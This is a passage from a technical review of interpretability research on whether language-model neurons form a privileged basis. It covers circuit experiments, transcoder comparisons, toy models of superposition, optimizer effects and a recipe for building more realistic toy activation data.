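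The benchmark therefore shows that circuits made of neurons are small, but not how much smaller they are than circuits made of random directions in the same space. The neuron circuits very likely need far fewer nodes, because post-activations have such heavy tails. But part of that advantage could come from gating alone. If most neurons are nearly inactive on both sentences, only a minority can differ much between them, whether or not any neuron has a clear meaning.

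Earlier checkpoints of the same model can serve as a control here, but an untrained network cannot, because it has no agreement behaviour to trace. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to Pythia models, which learned agreement within the first 2% of training. They counted how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to account for at least half of the behaviour. This number generally fell long after the behaviour had stabilised, and levelled off around halfway through training. The decline was not smooth. In Pythia-1B the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, and it jumped in two runs of a smaller model where the loss had suddenly increased.

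In a randomly rotated basis, a single direction takes up about the same share of the coordinates throughout training. If agreement depends on one direction per layer, a falling neuron count suggests that this direction moved closer to the neuron axes. The count could also fall because fewer layers take part.

By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head were enough to control most of Pythia-1B's subject-verb agreement. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of these units with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, the model's preference between the singular and plural verbs moved 83% of the way to its value for that sentence. Replacing the activations of the head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the part of the model they searched moved it 88% of the way. They selected some of the 18 neurons by hand, and the circuit leaves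 out a second, weaker route through another head.

### Capitals and sums

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also traced 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They first excluded 12 neurons that were active on every input. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attributions. From these they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". The groups match those that earlier researchers found using transcoder features in a different model.

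They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see how the answer changed. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that some individual neurons have a recognisable causal role. However, the neurons were selected by hand, which leaves 234 of the 257 unexplained.

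An addition circuit allows a more direct comparison with random directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski re-examined 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that earlier research had linked to addition. Setting them to zero lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. The earlier research had identified a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that carries the sum, then selected the neurons whose output directions overlap with it by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random direction in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream would have an overlap of about √(16/4,096), or 0.06, and the best of 14,336 random directions, one for each neuron in the layer, would reach only about 0.11. The 28 neurons therefore overlap with the sum's subspace far more than chance would explain. Random mixtures of the neurons' output directions would be a stricter baseline, since the layer can write more strongly into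 some parts of the residual stream than others.

### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

Transcoders offer a different test of whether the neuron axes are special. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, but the transcoder's training objective has no term that rewards matching neurons. The features could align with any directions, so if many align with neurons, that is evidence that the neuron axes suit the layer's computation unusually well.

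Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 publicly available transcoders with the neurons in the same layers. They measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each gated neuron has two reading directions in this comparison, one for each sign of its activation. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both have a similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron.

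Chance would almost never produce such a match. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer and a 2,560-dimensional residual stream, so the best match between a random direction and the 20,480 reading directions would have a similarity of only about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster, so the result does not depend on an arbitrary similarity cutoff.

Neuron features make up a minority of the features in most dictionaries, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. The table shows their share of all feature activations. The first column of figures covers one layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The other columns are averages across half of each model's layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

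| Model | One later layer | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.1% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.6% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |

In later layers, neuron features account for around half of all activations in most of these models. The steady rise with model size in the first column is less certain, because the averages over the second half of the layers in the Gemma models show no such trend. In those averages, the share of the dictionary made up of neuron features does rise steadily, from 3.6% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 17.7% in the largest. But all four dictionaries have about 262,000 features, while the number of neurons per layer triples. If every neuron received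 exactly one feature per sign, that tripling alone would raise the share from 5% to 16%.

### Early and late layers

In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are almost absent from the first layers but make up more than half of all activations midway through the model. Circuits also contain a larger share of neuron features in later layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced up to 200 prompts per model through the transcoders, neuron features made up at most 33% of the nodes in the first third of the layers and at least 38% in the last third. The averages over layers show the reverse pattern in two models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, where the share falls from 43% in the first half to 35% in the second.

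One objection to the transcoder test is that a transcoder imitates a function the layer builds out of neurons, so it might recover those neurons even if their weights were random. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated layer to copy one from Gemma 3 4B, and a copy with the same number of neurons reproduced 73% of the originals. But early and late layers have the same nonlinearity, so if imitation explained everything, neuron features should be about equally common in both. They are more common in late layers, so something about how training changes those layers must also matter, unless the transcoders are simply better there. A transcoder trained on a layer with random weights would show how many matches to expect from imitation alone.

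Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to a transcoder. This would fit a model whose first layers handle thousands of specific words and phrases and have far more features than neurons.

### What the other features are

The features that do not match neurons might represent real structure that is hard to see in individual neurons, or they might be a by-product of how the transcoder was trained. One check is to train two transcoders that differ only in their random starting point, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B for dictionaries of 32,000 to a million features. Of the features that match neurons, 89% to 94% had a close counterpart in the second transcoder, compared with 1% to 9% of the others.

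They also compared the features' reading directions before and after training. Neuron features kept nothing of their random starting directions. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, while unrelated directions in this space would have a similarity near zero. Much of what these other features read is therefore left over from random initialization.

A third comparison uses the layer's Jacobian, the matrix describing how a small change in each input coordinate alters each output coordinate. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real one. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

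These findings depend partly on the training method. The dictionaries in the first two checks allow a fixed number of active features per token. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead gave each feature its own learned threshold, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred in a second run, and only about 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the other active features had also moved far from their starting directions. The researchers cannot explain this large, stable set, which could contain real features that are not aligned with neurons.

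Initialization can also change how many neuron features a transcoder has. When the researchers started each feature's reading direction near a neuron's, 92% of features still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoders started near neurons reached the same loss as the randomly started ones, and did so faster. The training objective therefore leaves many reading directions undetermined, and the share of neuron features is not a fixed property of a layer. The neuron features in ordinary transcoders are still good evidence of privilege, because training moved them onto the neurons from random starting directions.

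### What neurons miss

Common word pairs such as "social security" are the clearest case in which a dictionary captures something that single neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished each pair from contexts containing only one of its words, then checked the passage that activated each unit most strongly. That passage contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons.

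The neurons carry the information jointly. The researchers measured how often a detector ranks a passage with the pair above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The best single neuron scored between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, while eight neurons together scored at least 0.98. This result is expected under superposition for features that are individually rare. However, the size of the gap depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, 21.7% of the features in one transcoder passed the test, but only 2.6% did in another trained by a simpler method.

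Dictionaries can also separate meanings in later layers. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder has features that respond only to "red". A weighted sum of four neurons reproduces the writing direction of one of these features with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The dictionary is useful here because it combines neurons that each have several meanings.

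A judging task shows how widespread such mixed meanings are. A language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which of the two a further passage activated. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons when the passages covered the whole range. This supports the SoLU researchers' later doubts about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

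A circuit can be small even if its neurons respond to several unrelated things, because it usually describes one input or one task. A neuron that responds to both recipes and chess notation would cause no confusion in a circuit for continuing a recipe. Such neurons become a problem when researchers want an account that holds for all inputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that weights between neurons are hard to read directly because each neuron contributes to several features and its role depends on the context.

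### Why earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries

Earlier studies reported that neurons make worse circuits than dictionary features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of units. The studies treated the coordinates of the layer's output as neurons, but these come after W_out, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts on them. The studies also ranked units with Integrated Gradients, which added noise to the ranking. Correcting both problems removed the gap on the agreement benchmark.

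Other researchers did use the hidden neurons, but kept only the most active ones at each token and passed their output on unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed that this works badly in Gemma 3 4B, where the error in the layer's output was larger than from always predicting the average output. They suspect an extra normalisation step after the layer is the cause. When they added a learned linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders.

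Transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture has little influence on the model's predictions. They trained the linear map partly to preserve those predictions, which somewhat favours the neurons in this comparison.

Dictionary features probably get higher interpretability scores because they are active on fewer tokens. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature points in nearly the same direction as the neuron it matches but is typically active on only about a third as many tokens. It leaves out many of the neuron's weaker and more varied activations, so it can look more monosemantic than the neuron.

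## What follows for toy models that assume a privileged basis, or none?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, which makes its neurons or dictionary features hard to judge. Researchers therefore also study toy models, which are small networks or artificial datasets whose features they choose. Each toy model makes an assumption about the axes, and researchers can check that assumption against measurements from real layers.

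### Two designs with opposite assumptions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks of both kinds. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must reconstruct x after passing it through a hidden layer with only m coordinates, where m is smaller than n, and errors on important features count for more. One design has a linear hidden layer:

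h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The ReLU acts on the reconstructed features rather than h, so the output depends on W only through the product WᵀW. Rotating the hidden layer by any rotation O leaves this product unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so the hidden layer has no architecturally privileged basis.

This design predicts how many features the layer represents, but not what its coordinates respond to. When features are dense, the network represents the m most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest. As features become sparser, it represents more of them in superposition, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in shapes such as pentagons. The coordinates are arbitrary at every level of sparsity, so counting monosemantic ones would be meaningless.

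The other design applies ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden coordinates are now neurons in the same sense as in feed-forward layers. With 10 features and 5 neurons, the neurons were monosemantic when features were dense and became polysemantic as features grew sparser. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron. For each sparsity level, Elhage and colleagues showed the training run with the lowest loss out of 1,000, though typical solutions were often similar.

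They also identified a serious weakness in this design. The network only has to copy its input, and a hidden ReLU does not help with copying. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them large and positive. Every neuron then stays in the range where ReLU is linear, and the axes lose most of their special role. Without biases, a network with enough features can produce the same effect by averaging over many features.

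"Toy Models of Superposition" also uses a task that needs the nonlinearity, in which the network must output the absolute value of each feature, with features ranging from −1 to 1. Two neurons can compute this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 3 features and 6 neurons, training found this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were dense, but sparser features shared neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features usually had their own neurons, while some other neurons were highly polysemantic.

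Many neurons had one main feature and weaker secondary ones. In one example, a neuron reads feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and writes to outputs 1 and 2 with weights ½ and 2. If feature 2 is −1 and feature 1 is absent, the activation is ½. The neuron correctly adds 1 to output 2 and adds only ¼ to output 1. If feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is absent, the activation is 2. The neuron correctly adds 1 to output 1 but wrongly adds 4 to output 2. Another neuron cancels this error by strongly suppressing output 2.

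A researcher who looked only at this neuron's strongest activations would see feature 1 and miss feature 2. Neurons in real language models also tend to look more specific to one feature at their strongest activations than across their full range, so the absolute-value design reproduces at least one property of feed-forward neurons that the linear design cannot address.

### A mismatch with a real feed-forward layer

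In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested sparse autoencoders on toy data and then on a language model, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Their toy data had twice as many features as dimensions, and they drew each feature's direction uniformly from a sphere. Each data point was a sum of a few of these directions with random strengths. Some features occurred more often than others, and their occurrences were correlated. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost perfectly.

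They then applied the method to the post-activations of a six-layer language model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The true features were unknown, so they relied on three indirect signs that had identified the right settings on the toy data: the number of learned directions that never activated, a plateau in the loss, and the agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The language model's results looked quite different from the toy data's. For example, even the largest dictionaries had no inactive directions, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features.

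The researchers noted, as one of several possible reasons, that directions drawn from a sphere have negative entries, whereas feed-forward activations are usually positive. Their model used GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17, so it is more accurate to say that activations of large magnitude are positive.

A commenter asked why they had made these assumptions and suggested measuring the distribution of the feed-forward activations. Sharkey agreed that measuring it was a good idea, but said they had avoided assumptions specific to feed-forward layers partly because the method should also work on the residual stream. The commenter replied that the mismatch was evidence that some assumption did not carry over to feed-forward layers.

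In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported a closer match between the toy data and a language model in *Minor sparse coding update*. The toy data now had eight times as many features as dimensions, and feature frequencies followed a power law instead of falling exponentially. The language model was also much smaller, with a 16-dimensional residual stream. They had not changed the sphere. They suspected that the earlier mismatch arose mainly because they had trained the autoencoders too briefly.

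The improvement doesn't show that the sphere is the right assumption, because the choice of axes barely affects a sparse autoencoder. Rotating the data and the autoencoder's weights together leaves its loss unchanged. The Adam optimizer breaks this symmetry, but otherwise the autoencoder would perform equally well on features that lie on the neuron axes and on a rotated copy of them. The comparison could therefore succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron basis.

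Positive entries could still matter, because they change the angles between features. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Flipping the sign of every negative entry raises the similarity to about 2/π, or 0.64, so the features are no longer nearly perpendicular. Features can be positive and nearly perpendicular if each uses only a few neurons. If each feature has equal weights on 10 randomly chosen neurons out of 1,024, the average similarity is about 0.01. A toy model with positive features therefore also needs an assumption about how many neurons each feature uses.

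### What the sphere implies about neurons

Suppose that a layer's activations are a sum of N features with strengths f and directions d, which come from a sphere independently of the strengths. Rotating the activations by Q gives

Qh = f_1(Qd_1) + … + f_N(Qd_N)

A rotated random direction is still a random direction, so the rotated data have the same distribution as the original data. No statistic can therefore differ systematically between the neuron axes and random directions.

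Heavy tails alone do not contradict this assumption, because sparse features can produce them in every direction. If many rare features have equal strength and K are active on average, the excess kurtosis across tokens is about 3/K along any direction. With five active features, it would be about 0.6 along both neuron axes and random directions. A difference in kurtosis between neuron axes and random directions would contradict the assumption.

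Real post-activations have such a gap, since their per-token kurtosis falls from the hundreds to about 3 after a rotation. The sphere assumption is therefore false for them. In ReLU layers, this is clear even without measuring kurtosis, because features drawn from a sphere would make about half of all activations negative, and ReLU never outputs a negative value.

Assuming no privileged basis may still be a good approximation before the nonlinearity, because the nonlinearity would create a gap between neurons and random directions even if features had random directions in the residual stream. Most of the pre-activations that Gurnee and colleagues measured had a kurtosis of about 3, as random directions often would.

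Current benchmarks still use random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, where some features depend on others. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the benchmark's main dataset has 16,384 features with random unit vectors as directions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 hierarchies. This is much more realistic than independent features and may suit autoencoders trained on the residual stream, but it does not test methods on data with a privileged basis.

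### Special axes without one feature per neuron

The assumption that neuron axes are special is well supported for post-activations, but the assumption that each feature lies on an axis is not. Bird's comparison of elementwise functions with functions that treat all directions alike supports the first assumption. Networks that treat all directions alike can still form clusters through their biases if the task requires clusters, so a toy model without special axes can still have structure, but that structure has no reason to follow the axes.

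In theory, a layer can also use its neurons without assigning a feature to each one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes, for each pair of features, whether both are present. Each neuron sums a random subset of the 0-or-1 inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are present.

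Suppose that each neuron reads 5% of the inputs. To detect features A and B together, a later layer averages the neurons that read both. If only A and B are present, these neurons all have the value 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are present, just the 5% of these neurons that also read C are active, so the average is about 0.05. With 1,000 inputs, each neuron reads about 50 and responds to 1,225 different pairs. The neuron is extremely polysemantic, but the calculation depends on applying ReLU to the sum of the particular inputs it reads.

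For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons the construction needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

Training doesn't necessarily find this solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a toy model on the same task and found a dense circuit in which every neuron contributed to every output. A forum version, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, calls the circuit a good example of features not aligned with neurons. But for any pair of inputs, the neurons fell into four classes, because each neuron had one of two weights for each input. A random rotation would blur those two values into a continuous spread, so the neuron axes are easy to recognise in this circuit even though no feature lies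 on one.

Such results can mislead. A related toy model seemed to compute ReLU for each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to an unintended matrix in the training targets that mixed the inputs. The advantage grew with the magnitude of this matrix and vanished without it.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a version that used the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Fourth powers penalise large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either ignore 50 of 100 features, with an error of 1 on each, or compute all 100, with an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors total 50 and 64, so ignoring half the features is better. The fourth powers total 50 and 41, so computing all of them is better. The trained network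 represented each feature with a sparse set of neurons, in a way similar but not identical to the construction of Hänni and colleagues.

The training objective can therefore affect whether features use a few neurons or nearly all of them. Since neither arrangement is built into the architecture, researchers should check either assumption against a real layer before building it into a toy model of a language model.

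### Features that occur together

Many toy models also assume that features are sparse and occur independently. Sparsity is plausible for many features of language, but independence is not, because words such as "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same text.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear hidden layer of *Toy Models of Superposition* but replaces its artificial features with real words. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of Wikipedia text. Interference between independent features acts like noise, so the network needs to keep them apart. But interference can help when words are correlated. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely, so it is useful for their directions to overlap.

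With 200 hidden dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers used weight decay, which penalises large weights. Their explanation is that storing each feature separately takes a vector of length about 1 per feature, so the sum of squared weights is roughly the number of features. If a network instead uses only the m main patterns of co-occurrence, the sum is m. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second sum is ten times smaller. In a model of that size, the months of the year lay in a circle.

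These results undermine the independence assumption but provide little evidence about neurons, because the hidden layer was linear. In the linear design in *Toy Models of Superposition*, correlated features tended to receive perpendicular directions when the hidden layer had enough dimensions, while features that rarely occurred together tended to interfere. If the same holds in feed-forward layers, separate training runs could combine the same unrelated features in one neuron, so a neuron that recurs across models would not have to be monosemantic.

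### Two features on one neuron by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and calls this incidental polysemanticity. So polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer has more features than neurons, though they are often taken as evidence of it.

The toy model has n features and m hidden coordinates, where m ≥ n. The hidden layer is linear, but training penalises the absolute values of its activations, which privileges the axes. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the coordinates. Reconstruction increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows and the others shrink to zero, leaving the feature on a single coordinate.

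Two features have the same largest coordinate with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one has to move. If the signs are opposite, they can share the coordinate, because each produces a negative value in the other's output and the output ReLU turns it into zero. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared coordinates is

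n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared coordinates if m is 256 and 4 if m is 4,096, and experiments over this range agreed well with it. Making the layer somewhat wider therefore does not eliminate the problem, since it would take about 16,000 coordinates to bring the expected number down to 1.

The training data contained only one feature at a time, so features sharing a neuron never caused an error. A commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on features occurring one at a time, but thought this fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. They also found that noise in the activations could produce incidental polysemanticity.

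The mechanism applies less directly to plain feed-forward layers, because a ReLU neuron cannot represent one feature with a positive activation and another with a negative one. Gated neurons can have activations of either sign, so a single gated neuron could represent two features in this way.

Random initialisation might also explain why separately trained models have such different neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained pairs of toy models on the same 64 features, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, yet almost no unit had a correlation above 0.5 with any unit in the other model. With 16 or 32 units, features recovered by sparse autoencoders matched much better between the two models.

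### The optimizer as a hidden assumption

The function computed by a toy model with a linear hidden layer has no privileged basis, but Adam can still treat the layer's coordinates differently from other directions. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied models whose loss depends only on a product UVᵀ. Rotating U and V together leaves this product unchanged, and WᵀW has the same symmetry.

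Singh trained such models to recover a simple 40-by-40 matrix from incomplete measurements. Many matrices fit the measurements perfectly, so the optimizer determined which one the model reached. Four rotation-equivariant optimizers, including gradient descent and Muon, came closer to the true matrix than five that act on each coordinate separately. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate step sizes with a single shared one, the relative error fell from 0.57 to 0.20.

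The effect also appeared in attention layers, where the query and key weights can be rotated together without changing the model's output. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. Gradient descent kept them equivalent, apart from rounding errors. With Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. These experiments show that the choice of coordinates can affect what a model learns even when it has no effect on the loss, but they don't show that Adam moves features onto the axes.

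Toy models usually give each feature its own input coordinate, which introduces another special set of axes and lets Adam adjust each feature's weights separately. Adam can't do this in a real feed-forward layer, because features overlap in the residual stream that the layer reads. The difference may matter, because *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) found that even small rotations of the data can reverse Adam's advantage over gradient descent in simple classification tasks. Anyone who trains a toy model with Adam should therefore repeat the experiment with rotated inputs and with a rotation-equivariant optimizer.

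### A recipe for more realistic toy data

For feed-forward layers, toy data should start in the residual stream and pass through a nonlinearity:

1. Choose a layer in a real model and record its inputs, pre-activations and post-activations on ordinary text.
2. Generate features with unequal frequencies, correlations and hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* does this by drawing correlated Gaussian variables and switching on each feature when its variable passes a threshold.
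3. Give the features directions in the residual stream, starting with random ones. Adjust the overall covariance to match the real inputs, including any unusually large coordinates.
4. Choose the input weights W_in and apply the real layer's nonlinearity, including the gate if it has one. Set the biases so that neurons are active about as often as real ones.

The input weights determine how closely neurons align with features, so a toy model is worth building in several versions. In one, the weights are random. In another, a chosen share of neurons each read mainly one feature. In a third, the layer learns a task that needs the nonlinearity, such as computing absolute values or detecting pairs.

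Modellers can use the kurtosis of a real layer's pre-activations to help choose how strongly a toy model's features align with its neurons. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a feature present on 1% of tokens adds 5 to it. Its kurtosis is then about 6.7, or about 3.6 if the feature adds only 3. Modellers can adjust the share of strongly aligned neurons until the spread of kurtosis across the toy model's neurons resembles that of the real layer.

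This recipe complicates the ground truth, because the activations are a weighted sum of known feature directions before the nonlinearity but generally not after it. ReLU applied to a sum differs from the sum of ReLUs. A method tested on post-activations should therefore be scored on how well it detects known features or the results of a known calculation, not on whether it recovers the original directions.

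Several comparisons with the real layer can reveal where the toy data are wrong:

| Comparison | Likely problem if the results differ |
|---|---|
| Shares of negative and near-zero post-activations | The biases or the nonlinearity |
| Pre-activation kurtosis along neurons and random directions | The degree of alignment with features |
| Post-activation kurtosis relative to the matched Gaussian baseline | Missing structure in the pre-activations |
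| Correlations between neurons | The correlations between features, or the overlap between input weights |
| Variation in vector length between tokens | The number or strength of active features |

Some of these statistics should be kept out of the fitting, since toy data will match the statistics used to construct them. It also helps to hold out a measure of how meaningful the neurons are, such as how much better the best neuron detects a known property than the best of an equal number of random directions. Toy data could match every kurtosis value and still fail this test.

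Finally, researchers can run their method on both the toy post-activations and a randomly rotated copy. A sparse autoencoder trained with a rotation-equivariant optimizer should do about equally well on both, but a method that relies on individual neurons should do worse on the rotated copy. If it doesn't, either the toy data lack the privileged basis they were meant to have or the method isn't using it.
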